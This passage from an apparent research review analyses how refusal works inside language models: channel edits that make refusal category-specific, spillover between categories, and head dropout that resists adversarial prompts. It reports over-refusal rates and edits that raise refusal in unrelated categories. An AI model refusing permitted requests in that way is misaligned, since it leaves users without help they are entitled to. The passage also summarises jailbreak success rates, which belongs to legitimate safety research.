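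Refusal was narrowest for crime and hate, where the original model already refused many harmful prompts. It was weaker and less precise for health and legal advice, where acceptable and unacceptable requests are harder to tell apart. This fits the idea that narrow refusal needs a clear difference inside the model between requests to refuse and requests to answer.

The benefit of selecting channels is less clear. For crime, it reduced over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% while refusing a similar share of harmful prompts, but for sexual content it nearly doubled over-refusal. Averaged over the five categories in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, refusal rates were 67.0% for harmful prompts and 5.6% for harmless ones with the selected channels edited, compared with 65.5% and 6.8% with all channels edited. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose α under a cap on over-refusal, usually 10%, which the control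 exceeded in several cases. The comparison may therefore favour their method, and it uses only one seed.

Another control edited the lowest-scoring channels instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced about 20 percentage points less refusal of harmful requests on average, so the selected channels do matter. In Gemma-3-4B, the average fell only from 69.0% to 65.4%. Many different channels in that model can evidently learn to produce a refusal.

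### Spillover between categories

An edit can distinguish harmful from harmless requests and still fail to distinguish one harmful category from another. Kasliwal and colleagues tested each edited model on the other categories, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit for one category often increased refusal in the others:

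| Test prompts | Original model | Edited for crime | Edited for the tested category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
| Health | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Legal | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual | 67.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The crime edit increased refusal in every other category at least as much as that category's own edit did. The health figures probably come from only about ten prompts, but the pattern is consistent. Kasliwal and colleagues consider this transfer useful because all these prompts are candidates for refusal. But for a developer who wants a model to refuse legal advice and still give health advice, it would be the same kind of over-refusal that the balanced copying networks showed.

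The selected channels also overlapped. On average, 57% of the channels selected for at least one of two categories were selected for both. Each category therefore shared about 73% of its channels with another, compared with the 20% expected by chance when a fifth of all channels are selected for each category.

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal uses a shared sparse subnetwork. But their scoring method compares the start of a refusal with the start of an answer, so it may partly select channels that handle those opening words. Most of the selected channels were in the first few layers or the last one, which is consistent with this explanation. Scoring channels on the difference between two categories of request might reveal more specialised ones.

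The edits mostly preserved the models' other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 1.5 points of the original in both models. However, the sexual-content edit lowered Llama's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%.

### Narrowness and robustness

Specialised heads might make refusal easier to control, but they could also make it fragile, so Huang and colleagues propose using dropout to train refusal into more heads. While the model trains on responses to 256 harmful instructions, each head has a 50% chance of being switched off, and the outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to keep the expected total the same. Because any head may be missing, the model can't rely on just a few. It also trains on ordinary instructions with all heads active, to preserve its other abilities.

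Huang and colleagues tested four models with four kinds of adversarial prompt designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
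| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

Refusal became much more robust with almost no change in over-refusal. Further tests showed that refusal depended less on any small group of heads. But the comparison is with the original models, which had no extra training on these instructions. A control with the same training but no dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal across heads.

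In principle, refusal can be spread across many heads and still be limited to harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses when its heads add a total of at least 4 to a refusal score. On harmful requests, a single head adds 6 in one model, while six heads add 1 each in another. Removing one of these heads stops refusal in the first model but leaves a score of 5 in the second, which still refuses. If none of these heads adds anything on harmless requests, neither model refuses them.

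Safety and helpfulness are more likely to conflict when a model is trained further. Yu and colleagues kept 96.5% of a model's safety during fine-tuning for helpfulness by leaving its small safety circuit unchanged. If refusal depended on most of the heads, protecting them this way would leave much less of the model free to learn, while training them could change refusal as the model learned the new task.

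The over-refusal test measures whether a model answers harmless prompts that look harmful. It also omits the kind of narrowness that the copying networks needed, which here means refusing one category while still answering a closely related one. Huang and colleagues' method could make this selective refusal harder if it leads more heads to serve several categories at once. Applying Kasliwal and colleagues' edits to models trained with and without head dropout would test this.
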